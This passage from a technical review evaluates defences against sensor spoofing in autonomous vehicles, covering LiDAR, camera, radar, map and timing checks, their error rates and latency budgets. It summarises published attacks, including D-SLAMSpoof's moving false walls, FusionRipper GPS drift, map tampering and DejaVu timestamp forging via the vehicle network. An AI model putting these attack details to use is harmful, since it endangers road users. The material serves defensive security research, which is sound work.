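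Estimating the movement from every past scan separately would take too long. Cho and colleagues calculate 10 seconds for 10 past scans at 0.1 seconds per estimate. Their method makes one new estimate per scan and reuses it for the older scans. It also thins out the point cloud, which saves time but can reduce accuracy.

Cho and colleagues compared the three methods on nuScenes data, using false objects with up to 200 points:

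| Check | Needs a detector | False alarm rate | False cars detected | False cyclists detected | False pedestrians detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Yes | 47% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | Yes | 21% | 99% | 95% | 57% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | Yes | 20% | 98% | 46% | 48% |
| ADoPT | No | Under 10% | Over 85% | Over 85% | Over 85% |

CARLO flagged correct scans about as often as attacked ones, so it was useless in this test. The LiDAR may explain part of the gap between this result and the original one. The sensor in nuScenes has 32 laser beams, while KITTI's has 64, so real cars in nuScenes return fewer points and look more like false ones. The counting also differs, because Cho and colleagues count a false alarm for each correct scan flagged, and a scan can contain many objects. A check with a false alarm rate of 6.9% per object, like Shadow-Catcher's, would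 wrongly flag about half of all correct scans with 10 objects if its errors were independent.

ADoPT's advantage is clearest for pedestrians, whose bounding boxes are often wrong because so few LiDAR points land on them. For cars, 3D-TC2 may have the higher detection rate, but with at least twice as many false alarms.

### Movement that no car could make

Software that tracks an object can predict its next position and measure how far the measured position deviates from the prediction. Tracking programs have long used a limit on this deviation, called a gate, to decide which measurement belongs to which object. A checking stage can use the same limit to flag impossible movement. This check needs tracked objects, so it also depends on a detector, or at least on software that groups points into objects.

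If the errors in the three directions are independent, the test value is

d² = r_x² / σ_x² + r_y² / σ_y² + r_z² / σ_z²

where each r is the residual in one direction and each σ² its expected variance. This is a simple case of the formula rᵀS⁻¹r that also works for pixels. In three dimensions, 99% of correct measurements give a value below 11.34 if the errors follow a normal distribution.

Suppose a car is 30 m ahead and the gap is closing at 10 m/s. The software predicts that the car will be 29 m ahead a tenth of a second later. The expected errors are 0.3 m in distance, 0.2 m sideways and 0.1 m in height. If the LiDAR measures the car at 28.1 m and 0.2 m to the side, d² is 9 + 1 + 0 = 10, and the measurement passes. At 27.8 m with the same sideways offset, d² is 16 + 1 + 0 = 17, which is over the limit. A real car would have to accelerate at 240 m/s², about 24 times the acceleration of gravity,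 to get there.

The variance has to cover both measurement errors and the manoeuvres a real car can make. A car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² is 4 cm from its predicted position after a tenth of a second, but 3.75 m from it after a second. The gate must therefore widen if the LiDAR does not detect the car for several scans.

A gate that accepts 99% of valid measurements produces about two false alarms every second when it checks 20 objects at 10 scans a second. Requiring several violations in a row reduces false alarms but delays detection. The gate also won't catch an object that an attacker moves by a few centimetres per scan.

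### Checking the driving software against the camera

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, use the same comparison of predicted and observed positions, but in camera images. PhyScout runs as a parallel monitor. It takes the camera images, the vehicle's estimated position and the boxes from the object detector, and tests whether the last two fit the images. It works in these steps:

1. PhyScout searches each image for keypoints, which are distinctive spots such as corners. It compares a pixel with 16 others on a circle around it. If 12 in a row are clearly brighter or darker, the pixel is a keypoint. A string of 256 bits describes its surroundings so that the software can recognise it again.
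2. From the shift of a keypoint between images, the software calculates its position in three dimensions. It keeps only stable points, which it has observed in more than two images and matched in over a quarter of those in which they should be visible.
3. It predicts where these points should appear in the next image, assuming that the vehicle's motion stays steady for a moment.
4. It matches each prediction with the most similar keypoint nearby, refines the estimate of the camera's position to reduce the differences, and calculates the average error that remains.

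The error is small if the driving software's account of the scene fits the images. Xu and colleagues divide the possible contradictions into five types. The thresholds are on PhyScout's own scale:

| Conflict | What changes | Condition for a flag | Needs a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global space tearing | The vehicle's estimated position jumps | The position changes by more than 20, but the image error stays small | No |
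| Global space shifting | The estimated position drifts | The image error exceeds 40 | No |
| Target entity confusion | An object appears or disappears | For a new object, the error inside its box exceeds 10. For a missing one, the error stays below 10 where its box should be | Yes |
| Target semantic confusion | An object's class changes | The class changes, but the error stays below 10 | Yes |
| Target flickering | A detection or class changes abruptly between images | PhyScout uses this change together with the tests for missing and misclassified objects | Yes |

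For a new object, PhyScout replaces the distance of each keypoint inside the box with the distance the detector reports. Suppose the LiDAR shows a false car 15 m ahead on an empty road, and a keypoint inside its box belongs to a wall 60 m away and 3 m to the right. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the keypoint appears 50 pixels from the centre of the image. At 15 m, the same sideways position would put it 200 pixels from the centre, and this mismatch raises the error.

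The logic is reversed for a missing object. If a car disappears from the detector's list, PhyScout predicts where its box should be now. If the keypoints there still match, the car is probably still in front of the camera, so PhyScout flags the disappearance.

### How Xu and colleagues tested PhyScout

Most of the tests used Apollo 7.0 in CARLA, a driving simulator. To imitate a false position, the team changed the vehicle's stored coordinate for 10 images. The change in position rose from 4 to 60, above the threshold of 20, while the image error stayed normal. In the drift test, they shifted the position by another 0.2 with each image. Apollo steered right to correct a deviation that didn't exist and hit a roadside obstacle, but the image error had risen to 132, over three times its own threshold. PhyScout also flagged an invented obstacle, a missing car and a car that the attack had relabelled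 as a bird.

These attacks altered internal messages in Apollo and left the camera images untouched. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes the attacks steadier and therefore harder to detect than real ones. It also means that PhyScout had unaltered camera images to check against in every test. A real attack on the camera could change the keypoints themselves, and the team acknowledges this gap. The tests thus support using a working camera to catch false positions and false objects, including those from a spoofed LiDAR, but they provide little evidence about attacks on the camera itself.

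The thresholds are another reason for caution. The team ran each attack in five scenarios, with five normal and five attacked runs, and set each threshold between the highest normal error and the lowest error under attack. For the missing and relabelled cars, a low error is part of the evidence of an attack. Thresholds chosen to cover all the attacks in such a small set will naturally perform well on similar ones.

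A test with a small ground robot did use a physical attack. The robot drove indoors at up to about 1 m/s towards printed stop signs 5 m away, some normal and some with a pattern designed to hide them from a detector. PhyScout flagged all the manipulated signs at angles of 0°, 30° and 45° and none of the normal ones. The paper first mentions 20 trials and later 10, so it's unclear how many these results cover. Even 20 would be too few to estimate a low false alarm rate.

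PhyScout took 55 to 75 ms from image to verdict in the simulator, and finding the keypoints took about 90% of that time. Apollo took 208 ms to turn the false data into a driving command, so the verdict could arrive in time to stop the command. Calculating new three-dimensional points took another 60 to 89 ms, but this ran in parallel and didn't delay the verdict. While the vehicle was moving, PhyScout used about 8% of the processor and 2% of the memory of a powerful server. It doesn't need a graphics processor, which leaves that hardware free for the driving model.

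The team also tried two adaptive attacks meant to raise the error and cause a false alarm. In a KITTI scene at a traffic light, they moved keypoints by 15 pixels each, starting where the points were densest. They had to move over 62% of the keypoints before the error changed enough to disturb the estimated position. An attacker on the street would need patches all over the scene to do this.

In the other attack, an optimisation program designed patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide to increase the error. The team placed each size at 10 random positions in one image. The average error was about 3.5 for the two smaller patches, far below any threshold. For the largest, the paper reports an average of 4.69 and a maximum of 4.51. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because an average can't exceed the maximum, but both are below 10, so a correction would probably not change the conclusion.

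Both experiments used keypoints from across the whole image. The box around a distant car contains far fewer keypoints, and a small patch could affect a large share of them. The results therefore support checks on the vehicle's position more than checks on single objects.

### Fog, speed and other robots

*Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, a 2025 extension by Xu, Deng and Zhang, presents the method as a defence for robots in general. Visual odometry estimates a robot's own movement from successive camera images. Any robot with a camera and an estimate of its own position could use the same comparison, but the paper reports results only for Apollo in CARLA and one small ground robot. The new robot trials include a pattern that hides an obstacle on an indoor door and one that makes a detector classify a stop sign as a sports ball.

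The extension tests more kinds of weather than the original paper, with 10 simulations for each attack and setting. Without fog, the method detected 99.5% of attacks. In fog, neither it nor the two other defences in the comparison detected any. Fog hid the contrasts that make keypoints recognisable, and the object detector's boxes flickered. A stage that relies on this method has to detect fog and report that it can't check the scene, because a missing flag in fog isn't evidence that there was no attack.

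The method also raised false alarms at motorway speeds. At higher speeds, fewer keypoints stay in view long enough to become stable, so the software makes more wrong matches and misclassifies them as a drifting position. This is a serious limitation because needless braking is especially dangerous on a motorway.

The thresholds are hard to reproduce from the paper. The text gives 20 for missing and misclassified objects, while the graphs show 10, as in the original version.

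### How well an object explains the radar signal

The checks on LiDAR shadows and penetrating pulses each use one consequence of an object being solid. The radar method by Engert and colleagues predicts much more of the signal, and compares a neural network's estimate of a car with the measured echoes. Like most of the LiDAR checks, it needs detector output.

To predict the echoes, the method first works out which sides of the car face the radar. It divides the edges of the box into cells 10 cm wide and predicts how many echoes each cell should return and how strong they should be. A surface that faces the radar squarely reflects more strongly than one at an angle. Wheels need special treatment because they produce echoes with a range of speeds. The bottom of a rolling tyre is momentarily at rest on the road while the top moves at twice the speed of the car.

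The software compares prediction and measurement using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. It calculates this distance for the position, number and strength of the echoes. It then rotates the box in steps of 1°, from 10° left to 10° right, and repeats the calculation each time. After rescaling each of the three distances to run from 0 to 1 over the 21 headings, it adds them up and chooses the heading with the lowest total. In one example, the network's own heading had a total of about 1.7 out of 3, and the best match was 6° away.

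In the test, the correction reduced the spread of the heading errors from 5.27° to 4.24°. The share of radar frames with an error of at least 5° fell from 23.7% to 15.9%. But the method isn't precise enough to trust blindly. When the researchers gave it the true heading on another set of recordings, it still turned the box by 3.35° on average. All the recordings show the same car in an indoor test hall, measured by a stationary radar with a range of 25 m.

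Engert and colleagues tested the score only for correcting headings. In its present form, it couldn't reject false objects. The software rescales the distances separately for each frame, so the total shows only which of the 21 headings fits best, and even a box around random echoes would have a best heading. To reject false cars, the software would need a limit on the distances before rescaling, and setting that limit would require measuring those distances for many real vehicles on real roads.

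## What can a stored map confirm, and when does it mislead?

A laser at the roadside can't change a stored map, so the map can help check LiDAR data. If the map shows a wall 20 m ahead and the LiDAR measures open space there, then the sensor data, the map or the vehicle's estimated position must be wrong. But this check only works for things that stay in place, and only if the vehicle's estimated position is accurate.

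### Facts that a map can test

HD maps differ in what they contain. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, describe several public ones. The Argoverse map holds the height of the ground, the drivable area and lane centrelines, while the Waymo Open Motion Dataset includes lane markings, speed limits, crosswalks, speed bumps and stop signs. Each kind of content predicts something that the sensors should record:

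| Map content | Expected sensor data | Harmless reasons for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Road surface height | LiDAR echoes from the road at that height | Water deflects the pulses, or the vehicle pitches forward |
| Lane lines | Paint at the mapped place in the camera image | Snow, worn paint or new markings |
| Walls and buildings | Dense LiDAR echoes from a flat surface | A lorry blocks the view, or builders have removed the wall |
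| Signs, traffic lights and streetlamps | A pole in the image and the point cloud | Something hides the pole, or it is too far away |

The surface check is sensitive to the vehicle's tilt. If the nose dips by 1° under braking and the software doesn't correct for the tilt, the measured height of the road 20 m ahead is off by 35 cm.

### A landmark check step by step

Many maps store a pole only as the point where it meets the ground. In *Pole-based Vehicle Localization with Vector Maps* (2024), these points have no height or type, so the software can't tell one pole from another. The map in *Long-term map maintenance pipeline for autonomous vehicles* (2020) also records each pole's height and diameter, so a check can compare those too.

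The check starts with the vehicle's estimated position (x, y) and heading ψ. For a landmark at (m_x, m_y) on the map, it calculates

forward = (m_x − x) cos ψ + (m_y − y) sin ψ
left = −(m_x − x) sin ψ + (m_y − y) cos ψ

Suppose the vehicle is at (100, 50), driving along the x-axis, and the map has a streetlamp at (120, 47). The streetlamp should be 20 m ahead and 3 m to the right, so the LiDAR should measure it 20.2 m away, 8.5° to the right. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels should show it 150 pixels to the right of the image centre.

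Next, the software must check whether anything hides the landmark. Lambert and Hays fill the gaps between LiDAR points to get a continuous depth map, then drop every map element that lies behind the measured surface. Missaoui, Noizet and Xu (2024), in *Map-aided annotation for pole base detection*, also use LiDAR to remove hidden poles. Both teams did this to prepare data for neural networks, not to detect spoofing. If an attacker injected a false wall into the LiDAR data 10 m ahead, the software would treat a streetlamp behind it as hidden and accept its absence. The software should therefore also look for the obstruction in the camera image.

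The comparison has three main outcomes. An echo from about 20.2 m away confirms the streetlamp. If the only echoes come from a building 35 m away, the pulses passed through the place where the streetlamp should be. No echo at all is harder to interpret, because a removal attack, a sensor fault or a poorly reflecting surface could cause it.

Thin landmarks are useful only at short range. A pole 15 cm wide covers 0.43° at 20 m but only 0.17° at 50 m, where a LiDAR that measures every 0.2° may miss it. *Automatic Image Annotation for Mapped Features Detection* (2024) reports that its LiDAR method missed distant poles because they returned too few points, and that it sometimes merged separate poles into one.

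### A missing wall and an unmapped car

A wall is a better landmark because it is wide and returns many echoes. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the wall goes missing when the data are false than when they are correct. As an illustration, assume that software fails to find an unobstructed wall in 90% of scans during a removal attack, but in only 0.1% of scans otherwise. The 0.1% includes demolished walls and errors in the vehicle's position. The likelihood ratio is

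0.9 / 0.001 = 900

so a missing wall multiplies the odds of an attack by 900.

For the car 15 m ahead, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1, because the map shows no car there whether or not the car is real.

The map can still help detect some false cars indirectly. If a detected car's lowest points are 80 cm above the mapped road, or its outline overlaps a mapped wall, the data are suspect. A false car at road height in an open lane passes both checks.

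### Errors in the vehicle's own position

If the estimated heading is wrong by an angle θ, a landmark at distance d appears to move sideways by about

d × tan θ

An error of 1° moves a landmark at 50 m by 0.87 m. A position error, by contrast, shifts near and far landmarks by the same amount. The table combines these with the error in the map, again by taking the square root of the sum of the squares:

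| Source of error | Assumed size | Shift at 10 m | Shift at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's position | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Map | 15 cm | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| Heading, good estimate | 0.2° | 3 cm | 17 cm |
| Heading, poor estimate | 1° | 17 cm | 87 cm |
| Combined, good heading | – | 18 cm | 25 cm |
| Combined, poor heading | – | 25 cm | 89 cm |

With a threshold of three times the expected error, the check could detect a shift of about 0.75 m in an object 50 m away if the heading is accurate, but an inaccurate heading raises the threshold to 2.7 m, the width of a narrow urban lane.

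Comparing several landmarks with the map can help identify the cause of a mismatch. If they all appear rotated around the vehicle by the same angle, the heading estimate is probably wrong. If one wall is missing and everything else fits, the cause is more likely in that part of the scene. Baidu's proposal to exclude a sensor that fails to find mapped objects would need to rule out a position error first, because a wrong position estimate could make every working sensor appear faulty.

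### When the LiDAR fixes the position it is tested against

Many vehicles find their position by matching LiDAR points to the map. The software searches for the rotation R and shift t that minimise

Σ |R × p_i + t − m_i|²

where p_i is a measured point and m_i the nearest point on the map. A later check that compares the same points with the same map will find small residuals, because the software has just chosen the position that makes them small.

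Suppose a long wall runs 5 m to the vehicle's right, and an attacker injects a false wall 4 m to the right. The matching software may place the vehicle 1 m too close to the real wall. The false wall then lines up with the real one on the map, so the check passes, and the vehicle steers 1 m to the left to correct an error that doesn't exist.

A position estimate that doesn't use the LiDAR makes the conflict visible again. Wheel sensors and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation, can provide one by tracking how far the vehicle has moved. From that position, the wall should be 5 m away, so the false points have a residual of 1 m. The estimate drifts, however. If the measured speed is wrong by 1%, the position is wrong by 1 m after 100 m. GPS doesn't drift in this way, but buildings can reflect its signals, and an attacker can imitate them.

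### Using lane lines to detect GPS spoofing

In GPS spoofing, an attacker broadcasts false satellite signals. Combining GPS with LiDAR and an IMU makes spoofing harder, but an attack called FusionRipper exploits moments when the other sources are uncertain. It first shifts the GPS position sideways by a constant amount, such as 0.5 m, and waits for the vehicle to stray. It then multiplies the shift by a factor such as 1.2 every second, so 0.5 m grows to 3.1 m in 10 seconds.

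Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, developed a defence called LD3, which runs after the software has combined the position data. It calculates the vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane in two ways: from the estimated position on the map, and from the lane lines in the camera image. It adds up the disagreement over time:

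S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + |D_map − D_camera| − b)

The constant b allows for normal disagreement, and LD3 raises a flag when S exceeds a threshold τ. The team used b = 0.6 m and τ = 0.1 m. Three successive differences of 0.65, 0.64 and 0.63 m raise S to 0.05, 0.09 and 0.12 m, so the third triggers a flag.

LD3 avoids much of the circularity. Its team found that current LiDAR localization is statistically independent of lane markings, probably because buildings and roadside features are more useful for finding a position on a map.

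LD3 detected all 562 simulated attacks in testing, with no false alarms. Without a defence, over 98% of the attacks succeeded. On average, LD3 detected the attack before the vehicle was 0.5 m off centre, and the vehicle would touch a lane line at 0.7 m. However, the simulated attacks came from only four recorded drives, and the team chose b and τ for their performance on those same drives. On a separate 25 km night drive, LD3 detected the attack in all 98 attacked segments and raised no false alarms in the 98 normal ones. Zero false alarms in 98 segments is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3% per segment.

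The tests on recorded drives may also make attacks too easy to detect. On a real road, a position error of 0.4 m creates a 0.4 m difference between the map and the camera. To imitate the vehicle's steering in the recordings, the team kept the false position 0.4 m to one side and moved the camera's estimate 0.4 m to the other, which appears to double the difference to 0.8 m. Simulations with full steering control avoid this problem. LD3 also detected every attack in those simulations, which covered four scenarios with 10 runs each, and the vehicle always stopped within its lane.

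Detection alone wasn't enough on fast roads. When the vehicle braked but continued to steer by the false position, over 75% of the attacks on one motorway recording still achieved their goal. LD3 therefore combines both estimates while stopping and gives less weight to the one that deviates more from the lane centre. With this method, no attack succeeded. In car park tests at 2 and 4 m/s, LD3 also stopped a real vehicle within 0.1 m of the lane centre. However, the lane lines came from the map and the true position instead of a camera, so these tests support the stopping method more than the lane detection.

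LD3 switches itself off where the map shows no lane lines, such as at junctions. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts (0.8%) succeeded in such places, because the attacker can't choose when the position will become vulnerable. LD3 also measures only sideways errors. If the estimated position is 10 m too far along a straight road, the lane lines still match.

### False walls that corrupt LiDAR localization

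A roadside laser can directly distort the position estimate. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), in which software builds a map from successive LiDAR scans and tracks the sensor's movement within it. Earlier attacks injected false points that formed a fixed, curved wall, which had little effect in places with many real features. D-SLAMSpoof instead injects a flat or L-shaped wall, whose points push the position estimate in a consistent direction, and repeatedly changes the wall's distance.

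The speed of the wall matters because SLAM software ignores a pair of points that are too far apart to match. If this limit is M, scans are Δt apart, and the wall moves between d_min and d_max, the most effective period is

T = (d_max − d_min) × Δt / M

For a wall that moves between 1 and 50 m, with scans 0.1 seconds apart and a limit of 1 m per scan, T is 4.9 seconds. The wall then moves at the fastest speed the software will accept. In the team's simulations, the errors did peak near this speed.

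The team simulated a laser at 100 places along each of three recorded routes and tested three SLAM programs. They counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 m, though the paper cites 0.29 m as enough to leave the lane on an ordinary road. D-SLAMSpoof succeeded 87.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the fixed wall. In an indoor experiment with a real laser and a Velodyne VLP-16, the success rate was close to 100%, but the 100 runs for each program reprocessed recorded data with different random settings.

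The proposed defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the movement calculated from the LiDAR with the movement measured by inertial sensors. It combines the differences in direction and speed into one score:

D = w₁ × E_direction + w₂ × E_speed

If D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the LiDAR position and relies on the inertial sensors. When the attack ends, SLAM restarts from the estimated position. In two simulated tests, 4% of the detector's flags were false, and it missed 3% of what it should have flagged. The team found it difficult to choose the weights for an unknown route.

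None of these tests involved matching LiDAR scans to a stored HD map, so the success rates may not apply to vehicles that use one. Random pulse timing may also prevent the attack.

### Old maps and roadworks

Lambert and Hays measured how often maps become outdated in six US cities. They divided city streets into tiles of 30 by 30 m and counted permanent changes to lanes and crosswalks over five months, using tiles that their vehicles had visited at least five times:

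| City | Changed tiles per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 |
| Detroit | 5.6 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 |
| Miami | 3.8 |
| Austin | 0.9 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 |

A 10 km route crosses about 333 tiles. If the map is five months old, about two of them would have changed in Pittsburgh, but in Palo Alto only about one route in four would include any changed tiles. These rates don't cover walls, poles or motorways. They also exclude temporary changes such as roadworks, which Lambert and Hays describe as far more frequent.

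Software that looks for map changes isn't yet reliable enough to explain each mismatch. Lambert and Hays trained neural networks to compare camera images with the map. On real data, their best version recognised 72% of changed scenes and 74% of unchanged ones, so it would wrongly report a change in about a quarter of scenes where the map was still correct. *Diff-Net* (2021) notes that when software detects objects before comparing them with the map, a false detection can quickly become a false map change.

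Reports from other vehicles can help explain why a vehicle didn't find a mapped wall. Wijaya and colleagues distinguish between changes detected during one drive and those detected over several. If many vehicles fail to find the wall on different days, it has probably gone, but if only one does, a sensor fault or an attack is more likely. Even then, the map may not improve quickly. *SceneEdited* (2025) reports very little support for updating the point cloud layer, which a wall check might use.

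Omissions from a map can also cause accidents. In May 2024, a driverless Waymo vehicle hit a utility pole in an alley in Phoenix. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists both the software and the map as recalled components. According to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*, the recall covered 672 vehicles, and the new map added a hard road edge beside such poles.

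Roadworks can make a correct map misleading overnight, because the mapped lane still exists but is closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which Waymo vehicles entered motorway construction zones. Six drove past signs for closed ramps, and seven drove between cones. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. The report attributes this to a failure to recognise the zones or to give them enough priority, not to the map. A check that gave the mapped lanes priority over the cones would have led to the same error.

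### Tampered maps

An attacker who can change the map can disable a check without touching the sensors. If the attacker deletes a wall from the map, the check can't detect that the real wall is missing from the LiDAR data. Adding a wall makes correct LiDAR data look false. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* describes several ways to attack a shared map that vehicles help update. Attackers can create many fake drivers with false GPS positions, alter messages on their way to the map server, or hijack the channel that sends updates to vehicles.

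A digital signature can protect a map file on its way from the server to the vehicle. The stage should also check the version number, since an attacker could resend an old map with a valid signature. But if the server has accepted false reports, it will sign a false map.

Some vehicles build their maps from live camera images instead, which removes much of the independence that makes a stored map useful. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that two such systems tend to draw both sides of a road with the same shape, so at a fork they may draw a straight edge where the road turns. A torch or a printed patch at the roadside can trigger this error. In tests on recorded data, the attack made up to 44% of the targeted routes unreachable, and the team also deceived a real test vehicle in five places.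 *TwinIR* (2026) describes an attack with the same aim that uses one or two near-infrared lights. A stored map would show the missing turn, unless it came from vehicles that had made the same mistake. Lou and colleagues warn that one vehicle's faulty map can mislead every other vehicle that relies on the shared version.

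## Can the checks finish before the vehicle must act?

A check for false cars is useful only if it finishes before the vehicle brakes. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the vehicle travels 3 m during every 100 milliseconds of computing. The time available for a check depends on how long the other steps between the first laser pulse and braking take.

### A time budget from sensor to brakes

The table shows how long each step takes when a vehicle responds to a real obstacle. The vehicle's LiDAR makes 10 scans a second and its camera takes 30 images a second. Xu and colleagues measured the times for the check and for prediction, planning and control when they tested PhyScout, their camera-based check, with the Apollo driving software. The other times are assumptions for illustration.

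| Step | Gate | Parallel monitor |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR completes its scan | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Data cross the vehicle's network | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Software waits for the matching image | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Check and verdict | 75 ms | 0 ms |
| Object detection | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Prediction, planning and control | 208 ms | 208 ms |
| Brakes build up pressure | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Total | 613 ms | 538 ms |

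The scan adds up to 100 ms of delay because a pulse may hit the obstacle at the start of the scan, but the software waits for the whole scan to finish. At 30 m/s, the vehicle travels this far before it begins to slow: 18.4 m with the gate and 16.1 m with the monitor. Braking at 7.5 m/s² then takes another 60 m. The gate therefore adds 2.25 m to every stop from that speed, even if nobody attacks the vehicle.

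At 50 km/h, neither design could avoid a real car that only became visible 15 m ahead. The vehicle would hit it at about 32 km/h with the monitor and 35 km/h with the gate, and the faster collision would have about a fifth more energy.

The monitor adds no delay to normal driving, but its verdict must arrive before the control software acts on false data. Once Apollo has a false object or position, prediction takes 104 ms, planning 94 ms and control 10 ms. The verdict must therefore arrive within 198 ms, before the control step starts. PhyScout's check takes 75 ms, which leaves 123 ms to spare. At 30 m/s, the vehicle travels 2.25 m during the check and 6.24 m before Apollo finishes its command.

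A check also has to keep up with the sensor. A new image arrives every 33 ms, so one copy of a check that takes 75 ms can examine only every third image. Three copies running on successive images would cover them all, but each result would still take 75 ms.

### The cost of waiting for three scans

A stage can avoid some false alarms by waiting until several scans in a row look suspicious. If it needs n scans and the LiDAR makes f scans a second, the extra delay is

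(n − 1) / f

A check that compares three scans taken at 10 Hz must wait 200 ms after the first scan for the third, and a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 6 m in that time. If the check then takes 75 ms to run, its result arrives 275 ms after the first false scan, too late to stop a command that Apollo completes in 208 ms.

The driving software may also need several scans before it acts. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an injection attack in which a moving false car has to persist over several scans before tracking and prediction make the vehicle brake hard. A monitor can use the same scans to check the data. Trackers also usually keep an object for a few scans after it disappears, which gives a check some time to detect a removal attack. This doesn't help if the attack has hidden the object from the start.

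A gate can still pass some data while it waits. It can pass the first two suspicious scans with a warning, then withhold the suspect points in the third.

### Published run times

The published times for different checks measure different amounts of work:

| Check | Published time | Work covered | Object detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 8.5 ms on average, about 100 ms for an unclear case | One detected car | Runs first, not counted |
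| ADoPT | About 100 ms | One estimate of how points moved between two scans | Not needed |
| PhyScout, vehicle's position | 72–75 ms | One camera image | Not needed |
| PhyScout, detected objects | 55–58 ms | One camera image | Runs first, not counted |
| Perception Simplex | About 50 ms, from the longest delays measured | The safety layer's two parts | Part of the safety layer |

CARLO, which checks for laser pulses passing through a supposedly solid car, has the shortest time, but that time is for one car. Checking 20 cars one after another would take 170 ms on average, more than twice as long as PhyScout's slowest check. ADoPT's time covers only the movement estimate, and the software still has to group the points and look for new objects.

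The computers differ as well. Xu and colleagues ran PhyScout on a server with an Intel i9-10900 processor and 32 GB of memory. In their test with a small robot and a 1080p camera, detection took 76–81 ms. None of these figures shows how fast a check would run on a vehicle's computer while the driving model is using the same memory.

### Why the average isn't enough

Suppose a check takes 20 ms for 99% of scans and 300 ms for the rest. The average is under 23 ms, but at 10 scans a second, about one verdict every 10 seconds takes 300 ms. These delays may also come when they matter most, because many checks take longer on crowded streets. If CARLO finds five unclear cars and tests them one by one, it takes about half a second, during which a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 15 m.

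Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that someone has proved or established by exhaustive analysis. The longest time in a test is only a lower limit on it. They recommend reporting slack and tardiness for each result:

slack = deadline − finishing time
tardiness = max(0, finishing time − deadline)

With a deadline of 198 ms, a verdict at 75 ms has 123 ms of slack, while one at 250 ms is 52 ms late. The share of missed deadlines and the longest run of misses are also worth reporting. Ten misses spread over an hour may be harmless, but ten in a row at 10 Hz leave the vehicle without a timely check for one second.

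There is no agreed deadline for all vehicles. Xu and colleagues use a limit of 100 ms, which they attribute to Mobileye and the online school Udacity. Gu and colleagues review other work that uses limits between 30 and 500 ms, and argue that the right value depends on speed, sensor rate, braking distance, system design and control policy. Developers therefore have to calculate a deadline for their own vehicle, and a limit that is safe in a car park may be far too long on a motorway.

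### When a check misses its deadline

Besides using a watchdog to mark unchecked data, a stage can limit the harm from a late verdict in four steps:

1. It runs the fastest checks first, so that some results are ready when time runs out. Packet checks and tests for frozen images can finish before the software starts comparing objects.
2. At the deadline, it releases the data with a list of the checks that have finished and marks the rest as "unchecked". If a late verdict then reveals a false car, the driving model can still delete that car from its memory.
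3. It drops any scans that are waiting and starts on the newest. Otherwise, if a check takes 120 ms and scans arrive every 100 ms, the delay grows by 20 ms with each scan and reaches a full second after 5 seconds.
4. It counts consecutive misses. After one, the vehicle can carry on. After several, it should slow down and leave more space, and if the checks don't recover, it should move to a minimal risk condition.

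Slowing down slightly can make up for a moderate delay in the checks. In the budget for the parallel monitor, the vehicle needs 76.1 m to stop from 108 km/h. If verdicts take 200 ms longer and the vehicle has to wait for them, slowing to 103 km/h keeps the stopping distance the same. Slowing down doesn't make unchecked data more trustworthy, so it can't replace the check for long.

### Old data with new timestamps

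Even a fast check can be wrong if the data are older than their timestamps indicate. ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, can pair each camera image with the LiDAR scan whose timestamp is closest, if the difference is within a set tolerance. It doesn't compare what the two sensors recorded. Shahriar and colleagues exploit this in an attack called DejaVu, which leaves the images and LiDAR points unchanged but falsifies their timing. For example, an attacker might change a scan's timestamp from 163 to 183 ms so that the software pairs it with a later image.

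The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, for instance through the diagnostic port, a flaw in the entertainment system or a component tampered with during manufacture. From there, the attacker can take over the clock that synchronizes the sensors, forge timestamps on a sensor's computer, or pose as a sensor and resend old data with new timestamps.

The team delayed recorded data by one to five frames, where a frame is one image or one scan. They tested two detectors that use both camera and LiDAR data, MVXNet on KITTI and BEVFusion on nuScenes, and a tracker called MMF-JDT on KITTI. Shahriar and colleagues give these scores for a delay of one frame, on scales where 100 is perfect:

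| Model and object | No delay | LiDAR late | Camera late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 84.1 | 9.7 | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet, cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 30.5 | 82.2 | 9.6 |
| BEVFusion, pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 | 85.0 | 25.6 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking of cars | 82.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.9 |

A one-frame LiDAR delay, about a tenth of a second in KITTI, cut MVXNet's accuracy for cars by 88.5%. Many of the lost detections may be boxes in slightly outdated positions rather than missing cars, because KITTI usually counts a car as detected only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%. A box 4 m long fails that test if it is more than about 0.7 m too far forward or back, and a car with a relative speed of 10 m/s moves 1 m in a tenth of a second. Outdated positions still matter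 to a planner, but less than missing cars would.

BEVFusion's score for cars was the same whether the LiDAR data were one frame late or five. This is surprising, because older data should match the current scene less closely.

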